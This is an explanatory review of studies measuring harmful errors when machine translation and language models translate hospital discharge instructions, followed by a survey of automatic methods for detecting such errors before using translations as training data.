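Hospitals send patients home with written instructions covering the diagnosis, medicines, follow-up visits and warning signs. Professional translators often need days, so some American doctors paste these discharge instructions into Google Translate or ChatGPT. Since 2019, several research groups have asked clinicians and translators to identify translation errors that could harm a patient. They found such errors in anywhere from about 2% of sentences in Spanish to 92% of short passages in Somali. Most of the studies count all kinds of error together, so it is hard to tell from them how often a negation or a unit was mistranslated.

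### Google Translate in 2019 and 2021

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) ran 100 sets of emergency-department instructions through Google Translate. Doctors had typed these instructions for individual patients, and the researchers deliberately included extra sets with medication changes. Bilingual translators translated the Spanish and Chinese output back into English. Two clinicians then judged whether each of the 647 sentences kept its original content and how much harm each inaccurate sentence could cause, and a third settled disagreements.

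Google Translate mistranslated 53 sentences into Spanish and 125 into Chinese. Clinicians thought 15 of the Spanish errors and 50 of the Chinese ones could cause significant or life-threatening harm.

Later accounts disagree about what these numbers mean. A University of California article by Kurtzman gives 2% and 8% as the harmful share of the inaccurate translations, while a summary in NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives them as shares of all sentences. The counts in the paper settle the matter:

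$$\text{Spanish: } \frac{15}{647} \approx 2\%, \quad \frac{15}{53} \approx 28\% \qquad\qquad \text{Chinese: } \frac{50}{647} \approx 8\%, \quad \frac{50}{125} = 40\%$$

The summary is right. There were 15 harmful sentences in Spanish and 50 in Chinese, whereas Kurtzman's reading would give about 1 and 10. Sentences about medication had potential for harm more often than average, at 6% in Spanish and 16% in Chinese.

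One of the worst errors came from an instruction to "hold the kidney medicine" until the patient had spoken to their kidney doctor. Clinicians use "hold" to mean "stop taking." Google Translate turned this into an instruction to keep taking the medicine in Chinese and to keep the medicine in Spanish, and the clinicians rated both versions life-threatening. The Chinese instruction means the opposite of the original, but a search for missing negation words wouldn't find the error because the English doesn't contain a "not."

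Another sentence is a real case of condition drift. In the original, the patient was to see their usual doctor the next day for refills, and to seek immediate care if they became confused or had severe abdominal pain. In the Chinese version, the "if" applied to both instructions, so patients with these symptoms are told to see their usual doctor the next day and also to get treatment immediately, while patients without symptoms are not told to get their refills.

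*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021) covered seven languages but much less text. Twenty bilingual volunteers, none of whom worked in health care, each read 20 translated stock phrases in their own language and explained in English what they meant. The translations kept the meaning in 330 of 400 cases, with rates ranging from 94% for Spanish to 55% for Armenian.

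Taira and colleagues' error rates for Spanish and Chinese, 6% and 18%, are close to the 8% and 19% that Khoong and colleagues found, which is some evidence that ordinary readers and clinicians notice roughly the same number of errors. But the 400 judgements cover only 140 different translations, and the Armenian figure comes from two people reading the same 20 phrases. The study also reports only average severity scores, not the share of translations that were harmful.

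A machine translation into Armenian replaced "ibuprofen" with "anti-tank missile" in instructions for treating pain. An error in Chinese was probably more dangerous. The English told patients that their level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high and that they should not take any more until a doctor had reviewed the results. Google Translate replaced "Coumadin" with "soybean", so the instructions told patients to avoid soybean, and they may keep taking a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

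### Language models and professional translators, 2024 and 2025

By 2024, researchers were also testing ChatGPT and comparing it and Google Translate with professional translators. Healio's *AI comparable to professional translation for patient discharges in some languages* (2024) describes one such study by Ryan Brewster and colleagues, who used 20 standard instruction sheets for children's conditions. In Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese, both tools made about as few clinically significant errors as the professionals. In Haitian Creole, the rates of these errors were 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google Translate and 8.3% for the professionals. Medical Xpress (2024) adds that an error counted as potentially significant if it scored 3 or lower for severity.

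Typing mistakes in the English can't explain the gap for Haitian Creole, because the translations into every language started from the same standard sheets. Brewster's colleague Priscilla Gonzalez expected similar results for any non-European language with a small digital footprint.

Which system translates better also depends on the language. In *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (2024), ChatGPT was much better than Google Translate for Spanish, but for Vietnamese, ChatGPT mistranslated 24.2% of sentences, compared with 10.6% for Google Translate.

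*Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency-department instructions. Both tools got at least 90% of sentences right in Spanish and Chinese. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Russian, ChatGPT-4 got about 89% right and Google Translate about 80%. Up to 6% of instruction sets had potentially harmful errors.

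Kokorelias and colleagues attribute the Russian results to long, hard-to-read English sentences and unusual uses of words. That may explain why some sentences failed, but if all three translations started from the same English text, it doesn't explain why Russian did worse than the other two languages.

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, published in JAMA Network Open in September 2025, reported a much less favourable result. The researchers tested Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation system, on 34 instruction sets that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. The hospital's informatics leaders had preferred a dedicated system because they worried that a language model would invent content.

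The researchers split the instructions into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words. Professional translators scored machine and professional human translations of each section without knowing which was which. They counted an error as clinically impactful if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care. The machine translations had such errors in 7% of Spanish sections, 41% of Vietnamese, 52% of Chinese and 92% of Somali. The human translations also had them, in 7%, 14%, 20% and 13% of sections, in the same order.

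Several of the errors leave sentences that look complete. One asthma plan told patients who felt unwell to take their rescue medicine, but its translation stopped after "I do not feel good". In another case, a warning to expect "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry".

Before the main test, the researchers tried to improve the system by giving it the hospital's professional translations: 1,917 documents in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Staff preferred the adapted version only for Vietnamese, but they compared just two instruction sets per language, so this is weak evidence that the extra data doesn't help. The vendor didn't offer this adaptation for Somali, where it was most needed.

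Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, tested ChatGPT-4o's translations of 20 free-text instructions into six languages. Forty-two linguists, clinicians and family caregivers scored the translations from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's Armenian translations averaged 2.4 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional translations. ChatGPT did worst in Armenian and Somali, but its Bengali translations averaged 3.6, about the same as the professionals' 3.5. Researchers usually count Bengali among the languages with little digital text, so Gonzalez's rule has at least one exception.

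### Amharic and Tigrinya

Nigatu and colleagues give the most detailed account of what goes wrong. They used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into both Amharic and Tigrinya, which are spoken mainly in Ethiopia and Eritrea. Half came from World Health Organization pages and half from discharge summaries at a Boston hospital. Two of the researchers, one a native speaker of each language, judged whether each translation kept the meaning and how much clinical risk it carried. A physician on the team who speaks both languages checked their labels.

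The researchers sorted the errors into six categories. Because patient data is restricted, they paraphrased the hospital sentences and changed the drug names and quantities, so those examples show the type of error rather than the exact text.

| Category | English source | Translation, put back into English |
|---|---|---|
| Medical terms and procedures | antibiotics | insecticide |
| Omission | strict non-weight bearing | strict weight bearing |
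| Words with several senses | masses (lumps) | collection |
| Word order and tense | you required a transfusion | you will require a transfusion |
| Figurative language | wean down this medication | cut off breasts |
| Measurement units | 5 pounds | 5 kilograms |

Mistranslated medical terms accounted for most of the high-risk and life-threatening errors. Many of these errors were systematic. In Tigrinya, "antibiotics" repeatedly became "insecticide" in both hospital notes and public health information. In one patient's translated instructions, the hospital had given them intravenous insecticide and was sending them home with insecticide to swallow. Google Translate also turned "gonorrhea" into "diabetes" and "fever" into "coughing". In Amharic, "seizure" became "erosion" and "blood count" became "blood pressure".

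Some of these errors would confuse patients, who might then ask for help. Replacing "blood count" with "blood pressure" gives them less reason to ask, because the instruction still makes sense.

Omissions made up a larger share of the life-threatening errors than of the high-risk ones. The missing text was a negation, the name of a medicine or a whole phrase. One Amharic translation left out only the word "adverse" from a warning that untreated syphilis in pregnancy leads to "adverse birth outcomes", so the sentence seemed to mean that untreated syphilis could lead to births.

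Hospital sentences were harder to translate than public health ones. Across both languages, 46.6% of hospital translations failed to keep the meaning, compared with 38.5% of public health translations. Of the faulty Amharic translations of hospital sentences, 7.75% were life-threatening, while the public health text had one such case.

The researchers chose sentences to collect a variety of errors, so these percentages are not base rates. They translated candidate sentences into the target language and back, scored how similar the results were to the originals, and drew sentences from three score bands. They also selected sentences by how many medical terms they contained. Both steps probably raised the error rate.

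An invented example shows how large the effect of the bands could be. Suppose that 5% of all sentences are in the lowest band, 15% in the middle and 80% in the highest, and that the translation is wrong in 60%, 40% and 10% of them respectively. A sample with equal numbers from each band and the full set of sentences would give very different rates:

$$\text{Sample: } \frac{60\% + 40\% + 10\%}{3} \approx 37\% \qquad \text{All sentences: } 0.05 \times 60\% + 0.15 \times 40\% + 0.80 \times 10\% = 17\%$$

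Serious errors also appeared in a pilot with 50 randomly chosen hospital sentences. 96% of the Arabic translations and 80% of the Hindi ones had no errors above the "clinically insignificant" level, but Amharic, Tigrinya and Bengali each had a life-threatening error in at least one of the 50 sentences (2%).

In the pilot, NLLB-600M, a small open translation model, made many more dangerous errors than Google Translate in both Arabic and Amharic. It omitted doses in Arabic, and its Amharic translation of an instruction to take a medicine every 7 hours "around the clock" also included "every hour". GPT-4o did poorly on a few Amharic sentences, translating "antivenoms" as "poisonous medicines".

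Nigatu and colleagues then tried two ways to reduce the risk without changing Google Translate. First, they had Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta language model, reword the English before translation. The model correctly converted 5 pounds to 2.27 kg and replaced the medical term "adhesion" with "tissue bands", which translated safely. But it also added details. It reworded a sentence about an amputee's "stump" so that the translation referred to the rest of the patient's hand, although the original didn't specify the limb.

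The second method was to translate into Arabic first, then into the target language. Arabic is related to both target languages and has far more training data. This method resolved some ambiguous words. For example, direct translation rendered a disease "progressing" over the week as "improving", while translation through Arabic correctly rendered it as getting worse. The method could not supply medical terms that Google Translate lacked in the target language, and it garbled more words than direct translation did by spelling them out by sound.

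For the hospital sentences, rewording the English cut the share of high-risk Amharic translations by 3.6 percentage points, and translating through Arabic cut the Tigrinya share by 6.8 points. Both methods reduced life-threatening errors but left some in the hospital text. For example, "antibiotics" still became "insecticide" in Tigrinya with either method. Rewording can help when the English is unclear, but "antibiotics" was already clear.

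### Studies from 2026

Results for Spanish are now very good. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 100 free-text instruction sets with a prompt they had refined on earlier samples. Two physicians and two medical interpreters reviewed the translations. One reviewer objected to "conmoción cerebral" for "concussion", but the team accepted it as one of several normal translations. The study found no harmful errors in the 100 sets, though the true rate could still be up to about 3%.

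*Evaluating the Safety and Impact of Large Language Model Spanish Translations* (2026) reports a similar outcome from a trial in which 43 patients received translations from the same model. A physician found one significant error, an ambiguous translation of "driving" as "conducción". Patients with a translation better understood when to return to hospital, but they did not better understand most other parts of their instructions.

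*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. The researchers wrote four instruction sets of 65 to 109 words, and one professional translator per language judged the translations. Copilot and Google Translate each produced two potentially harmful sets in Albanian and one in Portuguese. The translators found no potentially harmful sets in Vietnamese or from ChatGPT-4 in any language.

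Twelve translations are too few to establish that ChatGPT-4 is safe. If it made a harmful error in one translation in five, it would still have about a 7% chance of making none in 12. ChatGPT-4 also left "fetal" out of "fetal heart rate" in Albanian instructions about bleeding in pregnancy, though the translator didn't rate this as harmful. Google Translate translated "dates" in the same instructions as "appointments".

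For Chinese, the latest evidence conflicts with the Seattle study. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026) reports on 53 sets of instructions with their spelling mistakes left in. In Chinese, ChatGPT-4o and Google Translate were no worse than professionals on any of four measures, and their rate of significant errors did not differ significantly from that of professionals. The researchers let the machines score up to 0.5 points lower on a 5-point scale and still count as no worse, while the Seattle group allowed only 0.2. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because the Seattle system scored 0.91 points below professionals on the severity of its Chinese errors and would have failed either test. The different translation systems seem a more likely reason, though the texts and judges also differed.

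### Results by language and year

The table brings together the error and harm rates. A dash means that the study has no comparable figure.

| Language | Year | System | Inaccurate | Potentially harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2019 | Google Translate | 8% of sentences | 2% of sentences |
| Spanish | 2021 | Google Translate | 6% of phrases | – |
| Spanish | 2025 | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | At most 10% of sentences | At most 6% of documents |
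| Spanish | 2025 | Azure AI Translator | – | 7% of sections |
| Spanish | 2026 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 0 of 100 documents; 1 of 43 in the patient trial |
| Portuguese | 2026 | ChatGPT-4; Copilot; Google Translate | – | 0; 1; 1 of 4 documents |
| Chinese | 2019 | Google Translate | 19% of sentences | 8% of sentences |
| Chinese | 2021 | Google Translate | 18% of phrases | – |
| Chinese | 2025 | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | At most 10% of sentences | At most 6% of documents |
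| Chinese | 2025 | Azure AI Translator | – | 52% of sections |
| Vietnamese | 2021 | Google Translate | 23% of phrases | – |
| Vietnamese | 2024 | ChatGPT; Google Translate | 24%; 11% of sentences | – |
| Vietnamese | 2025 | Azure AI Translator | – | 41% of sections |
| Vietnamese | 2026 | ChatGPT-4; Copilot; Google Translate | – | 0 of 4 documents each |
| Tagalog | 2021 | Google Translate | 10% of phrases | – |
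| Korean | 2021 | Google Translate | 18% of phrases | – |
| Farsi | 2021 | Google Translate | 33% of phrases | – |
| Armenian | 2021 | Google Translate | 45% of phrases | – |
| Haitian Creole | 2024 | ChatGPT; Google Translate | – | 33%; 23% of documents |
| Russian | 2025 | ChatGPT-4; Google Translate | 11%; 20% of sentences | At most 6% of documents |
| Somali | 2025 | Azure AI Translator | – | 92% of sections |
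| Amharic and Tigrinya | 2025 | Google Translate | 39–47% of sentences, chosen partly for poor back-translation | – |
| Albanian | 2026 | ChatGPT-4; Copilot; Google Translate | – | 0; 2; 2 of 4 documents |

The rows for one language do not form a trend, because the studies used different texts, units and definitions of harm. The Seattle study, for example, set a low threshold by counting anything that might delay care as harm. Comparisons between systems within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies. The language models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Current ones may well do better, but there seem to be no harm rates for them in languages such as Somali or Tigrinya.

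### From sentences to whole documents

A patient receives a whole document, so a low rate per sentence can still mean a substantial risk. If each sentence has a probability p of a harmful error, and errors occur independently, the probability that a document of n sentences has at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The instructions in the 2019 study had about 6.5 sentences each. At 2% per sentence, the result is

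$$1 - 0.98^{6.5} \approx 12\%$$

The exact Spanish count, 15 sentences with harmful errors out of 647, gives an estimate of 14% of documents affected, and the Chinese count gives 41%. The true shares may be lower if several harmful errors occurred in the same document. The Spanish share can't be much higher, because 15 sentences can affect at most 15 of the 100 documents. Kong and colleagues' figure of at most 6% of documents is far below 41%, so Chinese translation probably improved greatly between the two studies, unless the later judges were more lenient.

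The Seattle researchers counted harmful errors both by section and by document, so their results can be used to check the formula. The 34 documents contained 148 sections, or about 4.4 each. The table compares the predicted and observed shares of documents with harmful errors.

| Language | Machine, predicted | Machine, observed | Professionals, predicted | Professionals, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
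| Spanish | 26% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 90% | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| Chinese | 96% | 88% | 61% | 59% |
| Somali | Nearly 100% | 97% | 45% | 32% |

The formula's estimate of the share of affected documents is a little too high for the machine translations and further off for most of the human ones. One reason is that errors cluster within documents. In Spanish, the machine and the professionals each had 10 bad sections, but the machine's were spread over eight documents and the professionals' over four. The formula also overestimates the share when it treats all documents as average in length, since these instructions ranged from 76 to 1,177 words.

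### From doctors' notes to training data

Unit errors are the only one of the five kinds of drift with their own category in any of these studies, and only the work on Amharic and Tigrinya has that category. It shows how much of the serious harm came from unit errors, but not how often sentences containing units were mistranslated. Lost negations are counted under "omission", along with lost drug names and phrases. Khoong and colleagues and Wu and colleagues report separately on medication instructions, but this category is based on the subject of the sentence, so it includes wrong doses, wrong drug names and any other error in those sentences. None of the studies has a category for hedges or conditions.

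Doctors' notes also have faults that most instruction datasets lack. In the 2019 study, one doctor typed "low back stain" instead of "low back strain", and Google Translate translated the typo literally, as a spot on the back. It also translated "ED", short for emergency department, as "education department" in Chinese. Spelling and grammar mistakes multiplied the odds of an inaccurate translation by 2.6 in both languages.

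Edited text can still produce harmful translations. Only 44 of the 647 sentences had such mistakes, and excluding them lowers the harm rate from 2.3% to 1.8% in Spanish and from 7.7% to 6.5% in Chinese. Medical vocabulary may matter more for training data. In Chinese, 12% of sentences with medical terms had potentially harmful errors, compared with 5% of the others, and a typical medical flashcard has such a term in nearly every sentence.

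The Seattle study also suggests that clean English is not enough to ensure a good translation. Of its 34 instruction sets, 27 came entirely from templates, which hospitals write in advance and reuse, yet the machine translations into Somali were still very poor.

The harm ratings transfer less well to training data. Clinicians rated what might happen if a patient followed a translated instruction, whereas the effect of a training record depends on what a model learns from it. An error in a rare disease's definition might get a low rating on a discharge sheet but teach a model something false, while a misspelt appointment time could be serious for one patient and irrelevant to a model.

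The right translation can depend on where patients buy their medicine. Wu and colleagues' translators often wanted medicine names left in English so that patients could find them at an American pharmacy. A developer building a model for people in Albania would usually want the names that Albanian pharmacies use, and would have to count some translations that these translators considered correct as errors.

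## How errors are found and repaired before training

The clinicians in the hospital studies found errors by reading every sentence. That is rarely practical for a developer with 50,000 translated records, so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. Every automatic check compares the translation with something else, and the choice of comparison largely determines which errors the check misses.

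| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | The translation and a human translation | A number | Small changes that reverse the meaning |
| Quality estimation (QE) | The English and the translation | A number | Wrong numbers and units, lost negations |
| Rules | The English, the translation and word lists | A list of mismatches | Errors that leave the listed items in place |
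| Back-translation | The translation | English text to compare with the original | Errors that the second translation repairs |
| Questions | The English and a back-translation | Pairs of answers | Changes of strength, and anything no question covers |
| Language model as detector | The English and the translation | "Error" or "no error" | Errors unlike the examples it learned from |

### Similarity scores and quality estimation

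The simplest scores count the words that a machine translation shares with a human one. Suppose the human version of the leaflet's warning, put back into English, is "Do not exceed 20 mg in 24 hours unless your doctor tells you to". One machine translation loses "Do not". Another reads "Never take more than 20 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor has said otherwise", which is safe. A basic overlap score is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both versions:

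$$\text{Dangerous: } \frac{2 \times 12}{12 + 14} \approx 0.92 \qquad\qquad \text{Safe: } \frac{2 \times 7}{15 + 14} \approx 0.48$$

The dangerous translation scores nearly twice as high as the safe one. Metrics used in practice, such as BLEU, are more complex, but they also reward shared wording.

Researchers at the University of Colorado compared such scores with clinicians' reviews of Spanish discharge instructions that language models had translated. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) reports that the scores often missed wrong medication instructions, missing advice on when to return, and errors in negation. As an illustration, rather than a case the team counted, researcher Yanjun Gao says that a translation that changes "take with food" to "do not take with food" may still score acceptably. The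 team also tried a score that compares meanings as lists of numbers, but warns that such scores may not reliably separate "daily" from "twice daily".

In *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors*, Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan (2024) collected about 800 critical errors that Google Translate had made in Arabic posts about mental health. Some reversed a negation, so that a person who wanted to die seemed not to. BERTScore, which compares words by meaning, still gave these translations an average of 0.91 out of 1. That average overstates the metric's failure, because raw BERTScores cluster near the top of the scale. A rescaled version gave 0.51.

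All these scores require a human translation for comparison, and a developer who already had 50,000 human translations wouldn't need machine translations. Quality estimation (QE) doesn't require a human translation. In a system such as COMET-QE, a neural network takes the English and the translation as input and predicts the rating a person would give. The network learns from human ratings, so it also learns how they weight different errors. If those ratings used the usual research weights, it will treat a dropped "not" as no worse than five stiff phrases.

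The most detailed test of such scores is a challenge set by Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022), in *ACES*. It has 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs and covers 68 kinds of problem, nearly all of them errors of accuracy. Each example has a source sentence, a human reference, a good translation and a worse one. In a unit example, the German has a stretch 100 feet long. The good translation says 30.5 metres and the bad one 100 metres. In an example about modal verbs, a freedom that "could end" becomes one that "will end". A score passes if it rates the good translation higher, and a tie counts as a failure. The result is

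$$\tau = \frac{\text{passes} - \text{failures}}{\text{passes} + \text{failures}}, \qquad \text{share passed} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

The 24 scores averaged a τ of 0.24 on examples with invented words or wrong numbers, dates, units and names. That is a pass rate of about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. COMETKiwi, the best system that needs no reference, reached 0.49, or about 75%. Omissions were much easier to detect, with an average τ of 0.71, but those examples omitted a whole phrase rather than a single "not".

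A developer's task is harder than ACES, which requires only choosing the better of two translations. The developer has one translation and must decide whether its score is too low.

Later work gives little sign that the problem has gone away. *ACES* (2023) reports that when the challenge set was run again the next year, the newer scores did not improve consistently across types of error. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found no single score that was reliable for every type. For *Pushing the Right Buttons* (2021), researchers deleted words such as "no" and "not" from translations and scored them again. Even a strong QE model missed the deletions, according to Oksanen's summary in *INVAR-Agri* (2026). In *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025), COMET reacted strongly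 to a changed negation in Tamil and Telugu but hardly at all in the other Indian languages.

QE scores are still useful for finding cruder errors. In the Classical Chinese study, every score was higher for a reasonable translation than for a scrambled one or a translation of a different sentence. A developer can use QE to remove garbled output or choose between two translation systems without relying on it to catch an altered dose.

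### Rules for numbers, units, names and negations

A rule-based check extracts particular items from the source and its translation and compares them. For a dose, it finds each number and the unit beside it, puts them in a standard form, and reports any pair that appears in only one text. It would catch 5 pounds mistranslated as 5 kilograms. With a list of medicine names in both languages, it would also catch the Amharic sentence that lost "amoxicillin".

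Oksanen tested a check of this kind on farm machinery manuals in 24 languages. A wrong speed limit or tightening torque in such a manual can injure someone. The check found all 1,094 number errors and all 383 unit errors planted in the translations, and it raised an alert on only 0.8% of the unaltered passages.

The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the planted errors changed exactly what the check compares. Oksanen also made 432 harmless edits, such as writing "N·m" for "Nm" or adding a thousands separator, and the check wrongly flagged 38% of them. It also can't convert units, so it would flag 85 Nm correctly rewritten as 8.5 daNm. A developer could fix most of these faults with more rules for each language. *SALTED* (2022), which describes how to build such detectors, warns that a first version nearly always gives many false positives. Its unit detector became more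 precise after the researchers restricted it to units that follow a number.

A more tolerant rule can miss real errors. If the check ignores all commas and points, it will accept "1,000 mg" left unchanged in a German text, where it means 1 mg. No comparison of numbers will detect a translation that swaps the doses of two medicines, because all the numbers and units are still there.

Rule-based checks work less well for negation words than for numbers. In Tang and colleagues' study of negation, only about one in four missing negation cues in the Chinese-to-English translations was a real error. That rate might be acceptable if a person reads the flagged records, but not if software deletes them.

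### Back-translation

Back-translation lets an English speaker check a translation without knowing the target language. A system translates the text back into English, and a person or a program compares the result with the original.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared back-translation with quality estimation (QE) in an experiment with 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. The doctors saw 28 English sentences from discharge instructions with Google Translate's Chinese versions, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. Thirty doctors also saw a verdict based on COMET-QE, such as "consistent with the source", and the other 35 saw Google's back-translation. For some of the sentences, the table shows how often each group decided correctly and the risk that bilingual doctors had assigned to the translation.

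| Sentence, shortened | Risk | With back-translation | With QE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy medicines and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Take doxycycline twice a day and Keflex four times a day | High | 94% | 53% |
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| You may take Norco, but do not drink or drive | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin for pain | Mild | 31% | 23% |

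Back-translation did better on all five, partly because the QE verdicts were sometimes wrong. COMET-QE put two of the nine translations with at least a moderate risk in its best category. But the QE group did better overall on a measure that combines accuracy with confidence, scoring 19.6 against 8.6, because it was better at recognising sound translations. A back-translation adds errors of its own, which can make a good translation look bad. That drawback matters less for training data than for patients, because a dataset of 50,000 records can usually spare a good translation, while a patient who gets no written instructions may come to harm.

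More seriously, translating back into English can cancel an error in the first translation. Oksanen recalls an early example in which a system mistranslated the idiom "tit for tat" and then translated it back perfectly. This can happen because the system chooses likely English. If the wrong foreign word usually occurs where English has the right one, the system produces the right one when it translates back.

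Back-translation hides more errors when the back-translator has been trained on similar documents. Oksanen fine-tuned a small open model, EuroLLM-1.7B, on ten of the machinery manuals, then had it back-translate two others with planted errors. The planted error was visible in 87% of the back-translations before fine-tuning and 67% afterwards, excluding removed conditions, which the automatic scoring couldn't judge reliably. For obligations weakened from "must" to "should", visibility fell from 94% to 30%. For example, one English sentence said that used oil "must be collected", and the altered Estonian said that it should be, but the fine-tuned model translated this back as "must".

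Oksanen's explanation is that the model learned the usual wording of English instructions from the manuals. In 40% of the training pairs where the English had an obligation such as "must", a faithful translation of the other language had none, often because that language used a plain imperative. The model learned to add "must" even when the source expressed no obligation. Its average COMET score rose from 80.0 to 84.9, so a developer choosing between versions of the back-translator by score would have picked the one that hid more errors.

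The same could happen with medical records, especially if a developer fine-tunes one system on a medical collection and uses it to translate in both directions. A general system from a different supplier is a safer choice for back-translation, but it won't remove the false alarms. Before fine-tuning, automatic comparison of the back-translations flagged 24% of the unaltered text, which would be 12,000 of 50,000 records.

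### Asking questions of both versions

Comparing two long texts is tedious, and small differences are easy to miss, so *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) uses questions instead. GPT-4o first lists the separate facts in an English sentence, and a second model removes any that contradict the sentence. Llama 3 70B then writes about three questions per sentence on average and answers each one twice, once from the English and once from a back-translation of the machine translation. If the answers differ, the translation may be wrong. The developer can read the answers or score them by the words they share.

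Ki and colleagues first tried this on COVID-19 text with planted errors. The average score was 0.815 when the only fault was a misspelling and 0.496 when the meaning of a word or phrase had changed, so the method clearly separated trivial errors from serious ones. It separated them less well in biomedical text with errors made by translation systems. Translations with only neutral remarks from professional translators averaged 0.736, and those with a critical error averaged 0.688. The difference is in the right direction, but it is so small that many translations with critical errors must score higher than many with only neutral remarks.

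The paper also simulates accepting or rejecting each biomedical translation. AskQE agreed with the human ratings in 75.75% of cases, compared with 68.85% for a score based on back-translation and 63.77% for xCOMET-QE. A cruder version, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, was right 74.19% of the time. Since a sentence had 3.4 questions on average, that rule must have accepted nearly everything. It was still almost as accurate as the best method, presumably because most of the translations were acceptable.

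The scoring can also miss a lost negation. If the English answer is "no more than 20 mg" and the other is "more than 20 mg", the two share four words and score 0.89. A person reading both answers would see the problem at once, which is a good reason to show reviewers the answers rather than an average score. The method also has trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", so it may be weak on hedges. It also depends on back-translation. Ki and colleagues expected a good system to be unlikely to hide errors when translating back, but Oksanen's results suggest that this depends on how the system was trained.

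### Language models as critical-error detectors

A language model can also read the English and the translation side by side and say whether there is a critical error. This avoids the return trip altogether. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, tested a range of models on English–German pairs. They report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares a detector's verdicts with the correct labels. Write TP for errors it caught, FN for errors it missed, FP for good translations it flagged and TN for good translations it passed. Then

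$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0. A detector that labels every translation good doesn't score high, even when most of them are good.

The table compares two of the test sets. GPT-4o planted the errors in SynCED-EnDe, while those in the 2021 WMT data are a translation system's own mistakes.

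| Detector | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no examples | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no examples | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| XLM-R-large, an older and much smaller trained model | 0.81 | 0.46 |

The task looks nearly solved on planted errors, but models do worse on natural ones. On natural errors, GPT-4o without examples did worse than XLM-R-large, and fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about 170,000 labelled pairs raised its score only to 0.51. Hospitals that want to keep text on their own machines have fewer options. *How Small Can You Go?* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that no model with fewer than two billion parameters scored above 0.39 on natural errors, even after fine-tuning. All these models are old now, and current ones may do better.

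Planted errors are easier to detect than natural ones because the detector has to find only one fault in an otherwise good translation. To build SynCED-EnDe, Chopra and colleagues took short, clean sentences of at most 30 tokens from government guidance and question-and-answer sites, translated them into German with DeepL, and had GPT-4o make one controlled change. In a fifth of the faulty test items, that change adds toxicity, such as an insult or an unsafe order, which is hard to overlook. A bad natural translation often has several faults, and the detector must distinguish the dangerous ones from the clumsy ones.

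The two sets differ in other ways as well, so planting can't take all the blame:

- **Source text.** The WMT sentences, from Wikipedia comments, are much messier.
- **Labels.** In SynCED-EnDe the builders knew where the error was, and they checked the test set by hand. The WMT annotators often disagreed, which limits how well any detector can score.
- **Definition.** The basic prompt asked about any major error, while the WMT annotators marked only five categories. A prompt that listed the categories raised GPT-4o from 0.33 to 0.41.
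- **Proportion of errors.** Half the SynCED-EnDe pairs have an error, compared with 30% of the WMT pairs.

The last difference explains very little, because a detector that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of good translations would have an MCC of 0.80 on the first set and 0.77 on the second. GPT-4o also did not succeed merely by recognising its own edits, because Llama did just as well. Measuring the effect of planting alone would require testing detectors on natural and planted errors in the same text, with the same annotators.

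Planted errors also cause problems when used to train a detector. Oksanen fine-tuned EuroLLM-1.7B on errors planted by software, so that it could compare the English and the translation directly. The model's detection rate on the test manuals rose from 22% to 90%, again excluding removed conditions. But it had mostly learned to detect the kinds of change in its training data. It detected at least 86% of numbers that had become ten times larger, but only between 4% and 55% of those that had become ten times smaller, depending on the training run. It never detected "Nm" changing to "N". A medical detector with the same gap could miss a dose of 5 mg that became 0.5 mg.

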